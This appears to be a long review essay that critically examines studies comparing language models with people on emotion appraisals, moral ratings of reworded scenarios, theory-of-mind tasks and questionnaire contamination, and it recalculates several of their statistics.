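| Which outcome? | Goal and control | 92% | 81% (GPT-4) |
| What did she want? | Goal and control | 86% | 89% (GPT-4) |
| Did she think she had control? | Goal and control | 73% | 87% (Claude) |
| Which outcome? | Safety and expectedness | 76% | 89% (Claude) |
| Was it safe? | Safety and expectedness | 70% | 61% (Claude) |

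In the abstract of the 2024 version, Gandhi and colleagues called the models "superhuman" in the conditions where they agreed with the majority more often than the average person did. They dropped the word in a later revision but still say the models sometimes exceed the agreement among people.

That comparison is unequal, as an example that is not in the paper shows. Suppose 13 out of 20 people think Amy is disappointed and 7 think she is frustrated. On average, people then score 65% for agreeing with the majority. A model that answered "disappointed" would score 100%, although it would understand Amy no better than the 13 people who gave the same answer. A model that gave the most common answer to every question would score 100% overall, which people as a group cannot do unless they all agree. The scoring can even exaggerate the difference. If 20 people split evenly between two answers,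 removing any one person's answer leaves the other answer in the majority, so all 20 count as disagreeing.

Claude's 62% on the emotion questions is close to the human figure of 64%, but it also means that Claude missed the most common answer more than a third of the time.

A second calculation that is not in the paper estimates how much of this score a reader could get by working out only whether the news is good or bad. In the stories about goals and control, two of the emotions (joyful and grateful) go with good news and two (frustrated and disappointed) go with bad news. A reader who guessed between the two that fit the news would agree with the majority about 50% of the time, assuming that the majority never picks a happy emotion for bad news or the reverse. Guessing among all four gives 25%, and people reach 64%, so telling good news from bad covers 25 of the 39 percentage points between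 blind guessing and ordinary human agreement. This reader might do better still if people strongly preferred one of the two words. For instance, if most people said "disappointed" whether or not Amy had control, always answering "disappointed" to bad news would beat guessing.

The question about control is more informative. The reader knows what Amy wanted, what she got and how she feels, and must decide whether she thought she could influence the decision. Knowing that the news was bad doesn't help, because Amy could be unhappy either way. The reader has to know what people take "frustrated" to imply that "disappointed" doesn't. Claude agreed with the majority on 87% of these questions, where guessing gives 50%. This is good evidence that it knows something fairly specific about how people use emotion words, though the task only requires matching each of four words to one of two answers.

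Step-by-step reasoning raised the models' agreement with people by about 7 points on average. The pictures raised agreement on the emotion questions by about 9 points, but the researchers had matched each face to the emotion in the table, so each picture nearly showed the theory's answer.

Gandhi and colleagues also checked whether the models could reproduce the spread of human answers as well as the most common one. They ran each model 20 times on every question and measured how far its answers were from people's. The models' answers were closer than an even spread over all the options, and the researchers concluded that models can represent "full response distributions". But an even spread is a weak baseline. The limited reader who can only tell good news from bad would probably beat it too, by never calling Amy joyful about a rejection.

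### The theory as scoring key

Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, kept the theory as the scoring key and collected no human answers. Their vignettes are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate, and a player gains most by betraying a partner who cooperates. In one version, John and Bill are on a game show with a prize of $10,000. They promise each other to choose "Split", which would give them half each. If only one chooses "Steal", he takes everything, and if both do, they get nothing. The other versions are about two chief executives who could share a business venture, and a couple who must decide whether to commit to each other or disappear.

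Each vignette has one of four outcomes. It may then add that John thinks the outcome is fair or unfair, or leave fairness out. It may also add that John holds himself, Bill or both of them responsible, or leave responsibility out. With three scenarios and three rewordings of each vignette, this gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 vignettes. The models had to predict which of six emotions John would most likely feel: anger, disappointment, joy, pride, regret or relief.

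Google's Gemma 7B matched the theory's emotion 57.9% of the time, OpenAI's o3-mini 55.6%, Mistral 7B 54.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 52.0%. Guessing would give about 17%. Yeo and Jaidka concluded that language models can reason about emotions to some degree but are poor at connecting outcomes and appraisals with specific emotions. These were small models, and newer ones might score differently. The conclusion is also a problem because the scores only show that the models' answers differed from the theory's, and without human answers we can't tell whether they also differed from people's. In Gandhi and colleagues' stories about safety and expectedness, someone who predicted the majority's answer perfectly would have matched the theory less often than these models did.

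Yeo and Jaidka's table of predictions makes the scores harder to interpret. It bases its predictions on the outcome alone, and it allows more than one emotion for three of the four outcomes. If both players split, for example, the predicted emotions are joy, relief and regret. If the vignette adds that John thinks this split is unfair, a model that answers "anger" contradicts the table but follows appraisal theory, because John's emotion should depend on what he thinks of the outcome.

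This conflict affects one of the main findings. In separate questions about how strongly John felt each emotion, some models, such as Gemma, rated his anger high whenever the vignette said he thought the outcome was unfair, regardless of what the outcome was. Yeo and Jaidka see this as a mental shortcut that links unfairness to anger without considering the context, although they note that it is consistent with appraisal theory. To decide whether it is a mistake, we would need to ask people how angry John is when he receives exactly the $5,000 that Bill promised him and thinks it unfair. Many might also say he is angry, because the vignette gives them little other evidence of how he feels.

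The wording did not fully determine the models' ratings. The vignettes stated who John held responsible as plainly as whether he thought the outcome was fair, but the information about responsibility made little difference to how angry the models rated him. Yeo and Jaidka had expected the highest anger ratings when Bill betrayed John and John held Bill responsible, but the results did not show this. The models answered correctly when asked who John thought was responsible, so they had processed the information. Perhaps the sentence about responsibility added nothing, because anyone who reads that Bill broke his promise and took the money already knows whom to blame.

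The models also had trouble inferring what the players had done from John's emotion, which Yeo and Jaidka tested with 150 prompts. The models tended to attribute anger, disappointment and regret all to a betrayal, in which John had cooperated and Bill had not. They rarely chose the outcome in which both players stole, although John also leaves with nothing in that case.

### People and models rate the same situations

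Researchers at Pennsylvania State University asked people and models to imagine themselves in a situation rather than judge somebody else's feelings. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) describes their test, CoRE, and a later revision of the paper includes newer models such as GPT-5.6.

CoRE has 270 everyday situations for 15 emotions. The researchers started from examples that participants described in a 1985 study by Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth. They used GPT-4o to write more, then had people check whether each situation suited its emotion. A prompt begins "Imagine that you recently", describes the situation, and ends by naming the emotion, such as "and you felt guilt". The respondent then rates 17 appraisals, including how pleasant the situation was, how much effort it required, and how responsible the respondent felt. After quality checks, the researchers had ratings from 41 people,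 with about 3.7 people rating each situation.

Gandhi and colleagues asked whether a model gives the same answer as people to each question. The Penn State researchers were interested in how the answers vary from one situation to another. With 17 ratings, each situation becomes a point in a space of 17 dimensions, and the 18 or so situations for guilt form a cloud. The researchers measured how far apart the clouds for different emotions were, and how spread out each cloud was:

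separation ratio = average distance between the clouds of two different emotions ÷ average distance between two random halves of the same emotion's cloud

A high ratio means that instances of guilt look much like each other and unlike instances of anything else. People had a ratio of 1.29, while the eight models had ratios from 1.90 to 2.53. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the newest models in the study, had the highest. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify the emotion from the ratings alone. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.26 with people's ratings and 0.63 to 0.80 with the models'. People's guilt about one thing apparently differs from their guilt about another in ways that the models' ratings do not capture.

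The materials did not determine this result, because the situations and rating scales came from appraisal research but did not fix how much the ratings should vary within an emotion. If anything, the models' ratings were closer than people's to a textbook summary of appraisal theory, with a recognisable pattern for each emotion. People's average ratings fitted earlier appraisal findings well for eight of the twelve emotions that could be compared, but not reliably for guilt, surprise, pride or boredom. The result for guilt fits Frijda's examples of guilt without responsibility.

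Part of the gap between people and models comes from how the researchers collected the ratings. Each human rating is an average over a few people, and different people rated different situations, so disagreements between people make the clouds more spread out. Each model is a single respondent, so its ratings lack this variation. When the researchers added the same amount of random variation to the models' ratings, the models' ratios fell to between 1.51 and 1.80. This removed more than half of the gap for every model, but every model still placed the emotions further apart than people did. The researchers also estimated that an unlimited number of human raters would raise the human ratio to only 1.39, still below every model's original ratio.

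Naming the emotion in the prompt could also have made the models' ratings more uniform. Someone who has read "you felt guilt" hardly needs the rest of the situation to answer a question about how responsible they felt. The researchers repeated the test on the models without the emotion word, and the ratios fell to between 1.47 and 2.01. The ratio for people, who had seen the emotion word, was about 1.31 in this comparison.

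Without the emotion word, the models also often described a different emotion from the intended one. The researchers gave the models' descriptions of how they felt to another language model, which did not see the situations, and asked it to choose among the 15 emotions. It chose the intended emotion only 53% of the time on average. It never chose contempt for the situations about contempt, and it chose frustration too often. People had checked that the situations matched the intended emotions, and the researchers treat the mismatches as mistakes by the models. But the human participants always saw the emotion word, so nobody knows how often they would have arrived at the intended emotion without it. Some of the situations may suit several emotions.

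The models resembled each other more than groups of people did. The average distance between two models' ratings for the same emotion was 2.37, compared with 4.14 between two randomly chosen groups of participants. Adding random variation to the models' ratings raised their distance to 3.76, so much of the difference came from averaging and noise, but a smaller difference remained for all 15 emotions. If several models agree with people on a test like this, it would be unwise to count each model as separate evidence.

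### Stories from people's own lives

*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) went further in using material from people, asking 1,000 participants in Britain and the United States to describe a recent emotional event from their own lives. The participants explained in their own words how they had seen the event, for example whether they had felt in control and who was responsible. They then rated 22 statements about it, such as "Someone else is responsible for this situation", and chose the emotions they had felt from ten positive and ten negative groups. For each of 500 stories, five other people and six language models read the story and predicted the writer's answers to the same questions.

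The scoring key here is what the writer reported, and this avoids two of the problems with Amy's story. A correct answer matches somebody who had the emotion, not just other readers. And when a model does better than people, the comparison is fair, because the model and the human observers are both trying to predict the same writer. These are the results for the two strongest models:

| Task | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
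|---|---|---|---|
| Error in rating the 22 statements (lower is better) | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Error in rating how negative the writer felt (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.237 | 0.251 |
| Score for naming negative emotions (higher is better) | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |
| Score for naming positive emotions (higher is better) | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |

The scores for naming emotions penalize both missed emotions and wrongly added ones. The models did better than the observers except on positive emotions, where the models tended to miss hope, gratitude and inspiration. This weakness depends on the averaging method. The table averages the scores for individual stories. When Sun and colleagues instead pooled the emotions from all the stories before calculating the score, the observers got 0.525, Claude 0.535 and GPT-5.2 0.517, which is practically a tie.

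Sun and colleagues also report that the models were worse than people at explaining how the writer had appraised the event, but this result depends on the measure too. Human judges picked an observer's explanation as the best 15.2% of the time and Claude's 14.9%. However, they judged Claude's explanations consistent with the writer's own 57% of the time, compared with 45% for the observers'.

Sun and colleagues' results differ most clearly from Gandhi and colleagues' in the effect of reasoning. With stories like Amy's, reasoning step by step generally helped the models agree with people. With real stories, Sun and colleagues had each model write out how it thought the writer had appraised the event, then gave it this text along with the story. All six models became worse at naming the writer's negative emotions, and GPT-5.2's score fell by 0.10. When the models received the writer's own explanation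 instead, they became better at rating the 22 statements. One possible reason is that Amy's story already contains the steps a model needs to reason through, whereas in a real story the model has to guess how the writer saw things, and a wrong guess can mislead it about the emotion. Sun and colleagues also noticed that the models' explanations used exaggerated emotional language.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues took cases where the writer and an observer had judged the event in opposite ways, and replaced the writer's explanation with the observer's. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 usually changed their ratings in the direction the new explanation implied. The researchers take this as evidence that these models are sensitive to appraisals. Any good reader would also change their ratings, because the explanation shows how its author judged the event.

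The models did badly at predicting where people would disagree. Sun and colleagues ran four of the smaller models repeatedly on each story and compared the variation in their ratings with the disagreement among the five observers. The models identified the statement that most divided the observers in only about 3% to 5% of cases, while picking one of the 22 statements at random would succeed in 4.5%. Five observers are too few to measure disagreement accurately, so even a very good model might not have scored high. The result still casts doubt on Gandhi and colleagues' conclusion about full response distributions for all but simple stories.

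CAREBench still relies partly on appraisal theory. Participants wrote their stories with the help of a chatbot that asked what they had wanted or needed and how the situation had left them feeling, so many of the stories probably mention a goal and some probably name an emotion. These cues help both human observers and models, so they needn't distort the comparison between them, but they make both sets of scores harder to interpret as measures of skill at inferring emotions. The 22 statements come from five appraisals that most versions of the theory share. Participants also explained their appraisals before they reported their emotions, so they may have made the two fit together, as people in Nezlek and colleagues' diary study may have done.

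### Amounts of money in place of appraisals

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, October 2026) avoids appraisal language altogether. Marks and Vollberg told models that they had won or lost between £0.20 and £12, and asked how this would feel on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). A model can tell from the wording that winning is good and losing is bad, but it has to judge for itself how much better winning £12 is than winning £2, and whether losing £2 is as bad as winning £2 is good.

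For gains and losses separately, they fitted curves of this form to the strength of the ratings:

strength of feeling = β × amount^ρ

Here β is the strength of feeling about £1, and ρ is how quickly the feeling grows with the amount. If ρ is 1, twice the money feels twice as good, and if ρ is close to 0, the amount hardly matters. When nine models rated each amount in a separate conversation, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37. Even at 0.37, winning £12 would feel only about 4.5 times as good as winning 20p, although it is 60 times as much money. Human ratings also flatten out as amounts grow. The usual estimate of ρ for people is higher, about 0.88, but it comes from their choices, not their ratings.

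Eight of the nine models also had a higher β for gains than for losses. On average, Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of up to £2 at 76% of the maximum happiness, but losses of the same size at 19% of the maximum unhappiness. In an earlier study with the same kind of task, people rated gains and losses about equally strongly. Most of the models differed from people even though good and bad news were easy to tell apart in these prompts.

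The procedure may partly explain the difference. The people in the earlier study rated one amount after another, so they could compare each amount with those before it. Marks and Vollberg did something similar with two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, by showing them their previous ratings. The curves became straighter, with ρ between about 0.34 and 0.56. Kimi K2.5 no longer rated gains reliably higher than losses. GPT-5-nano still did so for small amounts, but it rated losses more strongly above about £10. When the two models saw all the amounts at once, ρ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. Marks and Vollberg took their human figures from earlier studies and did not give people the prompts they gave the models.

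## Moral scenarios: near-perfect agreement and what rewording did to it

In the emotion studies, models agreed with people on only some questions, but an early comparison of moral judgements found almost perfect agreement. For *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate how moral or immoral 464 short scenarios were, from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. Its ratings correlated 0.95 with people's average ratings. Within one of the source datasets, the correlation stayed above 0.93 across genders and age groups.

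According to the online review *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, each prompt began with four rated scenarios, drawn at random from sixteen that the researchers kept out of the test. To check whether the model had memorised scenarios, the researchers also gave it the beginnings of some and looked at how it continued them.

The scenarios came from five published papers. Clifford and colleagues wrote theirs in 2015 to represent the categories of moral foundations theory, which holds that people judge right and wrong by several separate concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each vignette shows someone violating one of these, such as a man who whips his pony for escaping from its pen. Cook and Kuhn's paper, about misconduct outside work, also draws on the theory. In the other three, Effron studied why bad deeds seem less unethical when people encounter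 them repeatedly, Grizzard and colleagues studied how audiences judge fictional characters, and Mickelberg and colleagues collected behaviours for research on how people form impressions of each other.

So a theory determined what some of the scenarios were about, but the scoring key was people's ratings, unlike in Yeo and Jaidka's study. The 0.95 is still not evidence for or against the theory's categories, because a rater who thinks that whipping a pony and betraying a team are both just bad can score as well as one who distinguishes cruelty from disloyalty.

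Dillion and colleagues were more careful than many people who cite them. They called the result "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral judgements might be unusually easy to predict because they depend heavily on a few obvious features: whether the act was intentional, whether it caused damage, and whether it had a vulnerable victim. They also found that GPT-3.5, unlike people, didn't condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and that it rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

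### How a correlation gets to 0.95

A correlation depends on which items the researchers include, as an invented example shows. Suppose that half of the scenarios describe good actions, which people rate +3 on average, and half describe bad ones, which they rate −3. Within each half, the ratings of different actions vary a little, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Now take a second rater whose ratings have the same averages and the same spread, but who has no idea which good actions people consider better than others, or which bad ones they consider worse. The two raters agree only on good versus bad, and their correlation is:

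r = variance between the halves ÷ total variance = 3² ÷ (3² + 0.5²) = 9 ÷ 9.25 ≈ 0.97

If the second rater also agreed perfectly with people about how good or how bad each action is, the correlation would rise by only 0.03, to 1.

If the actions within each half differ more, with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 0.5, agreement on good versus bad alone gives a correlation of 9 ÷ 11.25, or 0.80. To reach 0.95, the second rater's scores would also need to correlate at about 0.75 with people's scores within each half. Dillion and colleagues' scenarios did range from mild to severe, so GPT-3.5's ratings may well have reflected some differences of degree, but we can't work out how much from the 0.95 alone.

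This can be checked for 30 of the scenarios. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) collected new ratings of them on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and published the averages for people and for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The scenarios closely resemble the invented example. People gave the 16 good actions an average of 2.99 and the 14 bad ones an average of −2.75, with standard deviations of about 0.3 and 0.4 within the two groups.

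These averages give a correlation between people and GPT-4o-mini of 0.99 for all 30 items, 0.56 for the bad actions alone, and −0.09 for the good actions alone. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the good actions were therefore almost unrelated to people's. People rated turning down a well-paid job at a weapons company lowest of the 16 good actions, while GPT-4o-mini rated it near the top. GPT-4o-mini rated giving someone a coat in the cold second lowest, while people rated it slightly above average. The overall correlation would still have been 0.99 if the two had agreed only on which actions were good and which were bad.

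This model differs from the one Dillion and colleagues tested, and 30 items are a small part of 464. Ratings near the top of a scale also leave little room for differences. But on these items, a model needed only to tell helping from harming to reach near-perfect agreement.

### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

Schröder and colleagues tested whether the agreement would hold when they changed a scenario's meaning but kept most of its words. They first put the 30 scenarios into a common format beginning with "Person X", then wrote a second version of each. In one, they changed a single letter, so that "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" ended in "to shave him". In another, they changed "wrongfully" to "rightfully" in "Person X worked on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners".

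The researchers recruited 400 people in the United States, of whom 374 passed an attention check, and randomly assigned each person to rate either the original or the reworded items. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and CENTAUR. Each model received the same instructions as the people, along with some example scenarios and ratings, and answered ten times.

CENTAUR is the most interesting of the four because its developers, Marcel Binz and colleagues, made it to imitate people in psychology experiments. They started with Llama 3.1 70B and trained it further on about ten million choices people made in 160 experiments. According to NOMIS Foundation's *AI that thinks like us*, the choices came from more than 60,000 participants, and the experiments ranged from risk-taking to moral dilemmas. Binz and colleagues wrote that CENTAUR can predict and simulate human behaviour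 in any experiment that can be described in natural language. Even *Centaur*, a critical commentary, acknowledges that the model predicted people's choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments.

| Model | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
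| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average ratings changed by 2.20 points, nearly twice as much as CENTAUR's and five times as much as GPT-4o-mini's. CENTAUR did about as well as the Llama model it came from, so training on ten million human choices apparently made no difference on this test.

The published averages for individual items show how differently people and GPT-4o-mini reacted:

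| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut → running on the course to win a marathon | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
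| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour → mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Rescuing a kitten from a tree → a tree from a kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

People's average rating changed sign for eight of the 30 items after rewording, while GPT-4o-mini's never did. The Nautilus magazine essay *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026) reports that CENTAUR judged shaming and shaving the elder to be morally equivalent, but the ratings Schröder and colleagues print for this pair are GPT-4o-mini's.

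People's average ratings of the original items correlate 0.54 with their average ratings of the reworded ones, so anyone who missed the changed words and repeated the original ratings would score 0.54. Neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4o-mini beat this shallow baseline. Llama and CENTAUR beat it slightly, at 0.64 and 0.61.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to text that looks similar rather than to text with a similar meaning, and they recommend that psychologists stop using models as participants. The evidence from GPT-4o-mini fits this conclusion well, because its ratings of the original and reworded items correlate at 0.99. For Llama and CENTAUR the correlations are 0.80 and 0.83, and neither differs significantly from the 0.54 for people after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers therefore also tested whether a single line could describe how ratings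 of the reworded items depended on ratings of the originals for both people and a model. Separate lines fitted significantly better for both models, so CENTAUR did respond to the rewording, but not as people did.

### Typing errors, divided opinions and old models

The models may have understood the reworded sentences and corrected them. People who type "rescued a tree from an injured kitten" into a chatbot have usually made a mistake, and a helpful chatbot answers the question they meant to ask. A model with this habit would rate the rescue of the kitten instead, so we couldn't tell from its rating whether it had understood the reworded sentence.

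Schröder and colleagues anticipated this and warned both people and models that some behaviours might seem bizarre and that surprising words were not errors. But the habit could persist despite the warning, and the researchers asked only for ratings. Asking each model to repeat or explain the scenario before rating it would have helped to distinguish a model that misread the sentence from one that silently corrected it.

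GPT-4o-mini's four largest changes give this explanation some support. In three of them, the new sentence describes something ordinary or at least possible: killing rats, copying a classmate's notes instead of the exam answers, and taking a wounded combatant's hand instead of breaking it. The fourth was for a morgue employee who removes a pizza from a dead body instead of eating it there. The model's ratings hardly changed for the mosquito or the tree, but they also hardly changed for the rightfully convicted prisoners, and that sentence isn't odd. The model rated running on the course to win a marathon −3.90, almost the worst score possible, and no likely typing error turns "took a shortcut" into "ran". The correction habit can't easily explain these last two cases. The reason for a wrong answer also doesn't matter much to a researcher who wants to replace participants with a model.

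People also disagreed more about the reworded items. The standard deviation of their ratings averaged about 1.6 for the original items and 2.2 for the reworded ones. For the item about rightfully convicted prisoners, it was 2.93 on a scale only eight points wide, so although the average rating was −1.35, some people strongly disapproved and others approved. Perhaps some of them thought of prisoners with unjustly long sentences, and others didn't read carefully.

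The averages are still reliable despite this disagreement, because each comes from roughly 190 people. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the averages of two groups this size would correlate about 0.98 on the reworded items. If individual differences are independent from item to item, a typical participant's ratings would correlate about 0.87 with the group average on the original items, but only about 0.5 on the reworded ones. The second figure would be somewhat higher if some of the disagreement comes from people who judge everything more harshly than others do. The models' scores of 0.46 to 0.64 are about what one might expect from an ordinary participant.

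That makes the drop in correlation less impressive. It happened partly because the new wording broke up the two tight groups of good and bad actions that had made a correlation of 0.99 easy to reach. People's average rating was within one point of neutral for 11 of the reworded items and none of the originals. Better evidence that the models differ from people is how little the models' ratings changed, along with the items where people reversed their judgement and GPT-4o-mini did not. Individual participants also disagree with the average, each in their own way, but they have no reason to repeat the ratings that other people gave to a different sentence.

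Finally, all four models are old. GPT-3.5 was already outdated in 2025, GPT-4o-mini was a small model even when it was new, and CENTAUR inherits the limits of a Llama model from 2024. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 30 pairs on the models of 2026, which might do much better. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) report that GPT-5 was nearly perfect on a task about what a character falsely believes, while GPT-4o-mini made many errors. GPT-4o-mini's answer about the marathon therefore does not establish a permanent limit on language models.

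CENTAUR's developers don't appear to have answered Schröder and colleagues in print either. Before that study appeared, they had described their own test in which they changed the wording. The New York Times (2025) reports that people who had learned to search for treasure in a spaceship kept the same strategy when the researchers replaced the spaceship with a flying carpet, and so did CENTAUR. Binz saw this as evidence that the model generalises. But the flying carpet left the underlying problem the same, so a model could succeed by carrying on as before. That was a mistake in Schröder and colleagues' test, which kept the words and changed the problem. CENTAUR could therefore pass the first test and fail the second without contradiction.

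### Newer models and more ordinary changes

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun, though it uses different scenarios. Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, on dilemmas about whether to follow or break a moral rule. In one, the only way to save hostages from a criminal gang is to kill the gang's leader. They took the dilemmas from the part of an existing collection with no obvious right answer, which avoids the two tight groups that made the earlier correlation so easy to achieve.

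They had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each dilemma, based on theories of moral judgement. One variation spells out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, another describes the victims' suffering vividly, and the third turns strangers into the decision-maker's family. For each variation, they calculated:

shift = P(break the rule, with the variation) − P(break the rule, original dilemma)

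Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. This counts against the idea that models are insensitive to small changes in general. People shifted in the same direction, but this is weak evidence that the models resemble them, because every variation explicitly adds a reason to break the rule. The size of the shifts was less predictable. People shifted most when the victims were family (12 points) and least when the text spelled out the harm (8 points), while spelling out the harm produced the largest shift in most of the models.

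Sauter and Schirmer also compared people and models on 20 of the dilemmas. They sorted each answer into rule-breaking, rule-following or ambiguous, and separately checked whether a model's answers shifted most where people's did. GPT-4o-mini's answers matched people's on 65% of the original dilemmas. OpenHermes, an older open model, matched on only 35%, but its shifts followed people's more closely for two of the three variations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched on 50%, and its shifts correlated only weakly with people's (rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.40). Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model's answers can match people's on the original dilemmas without shifting when people's do.

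The conclusion is plausible, but the human data are thin. Only 132 people took part, and each saw one version of each dilemma, so if the versions were evenly divided, about 33 people judged each one. With so few, chance could easily move the result for one dilemma by 12 points, which is as large as the average shift the researchers were trying to measure. A rank correlation across 20 dilemmas has to reach about 0.45 to differ clearly from zero, and most of the published ones don't. The study therefore gives little basis for ranking the models by how closely their responses to rewording match people's.

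### The transparent bag

Researchers had already tested language models by making small changes to the meaning of stories about false beliefs. In one standard story, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". A reader who tracks Sam's beliefs will say that she expects chocolate. Psychologists use such stories to test for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, recount that GPT-4 solved 75% of one set of these tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. But when Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made changes such as giving Sam a transparent bag, GPT-3.5 still answered that she would believe the label.

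Newer models do much better on some altered stories. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, so that models couldn't have seen them in training. In one, Jake finds a see-through shoe box that contains toys but has a shoe label. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Claude with step-by-step reasoning all answered correctly, while Claude without it got half marks. In another, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and leaves the room, and Lin moves the flower to an aquarium. GPT-5 got half marks and every other model failed, because the models answered that Adu would look in the bag when he came back. All the models failed a similar story in which Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase.

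According to the scoring key, Adu will see the flower as soon as he walks in. But in the story he "doesn't know what happened in the room", and there is no mention of him looking around before he decides where to search. Many people might choose the bag too. De Haan and colleagues did not test the stories on people, and they concede that the changes may be less trivial than they seem, since a reader has to picture the room. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) found that models improved significantly when the story stated an inference that people usually make themselves, for example that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. A model can therefore answer wrongly because it lacks a piece of common sense about bags, even if it can reason about beliefs.

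The best models tested still have trouble with longer conversations. The LessWrong post *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* uses a score that requires a model to answer every version of a question correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023 and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, compared with 87.5 for people.

Hu and colleagues think that researchers disagree about these results partly because some care only about a model's answers and others about how it reaches them. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied the process, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They found a group of components that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The components did this for a character's false belief, but also for an outdated photograph, which involves nobody's point of view, and for tasks that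 contained no natural language. When this model answers correctly about Sam's chocolate, it is at least partly using a general ability to detect that a record is wrong. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it also has a mechanism only for beliefs.

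## Classic experiments with and without their names

A model that predicts Sam will believe the label on a transparent bag may be responding to the famous version of the story instead of the one in the prompt. This problem is worse with psychology's best-known experiments, because textbooks include their results along with their procedures. A researcher can name the experiment in the prompt (a named condition) or present the same task without the name (a blind condition). If the humanlike result appears only in the named condition, the task alone didn't produce it.

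### People who know the hypothesis

Orne's argument about demand characteristics began with how obliging people become once they agree to take part in research. An experimenter asked some acquaintances for a favour and asked other people to take part in a short experiment. Once they agreed, the experimenter told them to do five push-ups. The response was usually "Why?" from those doing a favour and "Where?" from those in the experiment.

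Orne's group then looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. They gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions on each sheet, and took away the participant's watch. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. In another version, participants followed instructions on a card to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start the next one. They continued for several hours and later explained the task as an endurance test or something similar. These were informal trials with three or four people per group.

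Orne concluded that participants want to be good subjects, and he noted how often they ask afterwards whether they ruined the experiment. In one of his early studies, the predicted effect appeared only in people who could state the hypothesis. But he suspected that cues work best when they are not too obvious, because a participant who knows exactly what the experimenter expects may try so hard to be honest that the results shift the other way.

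Later studies found that people who know a study's hypothesis do not reliably act on it. In *The good-subject effect* (2008), someone secretly working with the researchers told 100 participants the supposed hypothesis before a laboratory task. The participants tended to confirm it, but how much depended on their attitude to the experiment or the experimenter. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies that gave people explicit cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by a small amount, 0.21 standard deviations, but individual effects were estimated to range from 0.89 standard deviations towards it to 0.46 away from it. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth told participants in economic games what the researchers hoped to see, and estimated that typical demand effects were about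 0.13 standard deviations.

In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,254 people online and told about half of them, chosen at random, what the study was testing. The experiments were a dictator game (in which a person decides how much of a sum of money to share), a moral dilemma in a vignette, and an exercise meant to change attitudes to a social group. Participants who were told changed their beliefs about the hypothesis, so they had read and understood what they were told. But the researchers found no evidence that the information changed their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. People who answer surveys online may care less about pleasing an experimenter than Orne's volunteers did.

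### What a model knows about the test

In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for prior exposure to four well-known questionnaires on personality, values, moral concerns and "dark" traits such as narcissism. They removed the most informative word from each item, such as "reserved" from "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asked the models to supply it. GPT-5 got 79% of the words right, and the average model got 39%. Many words would fit such a gap, so GPT-5's score is good evidence that it had learned the items.

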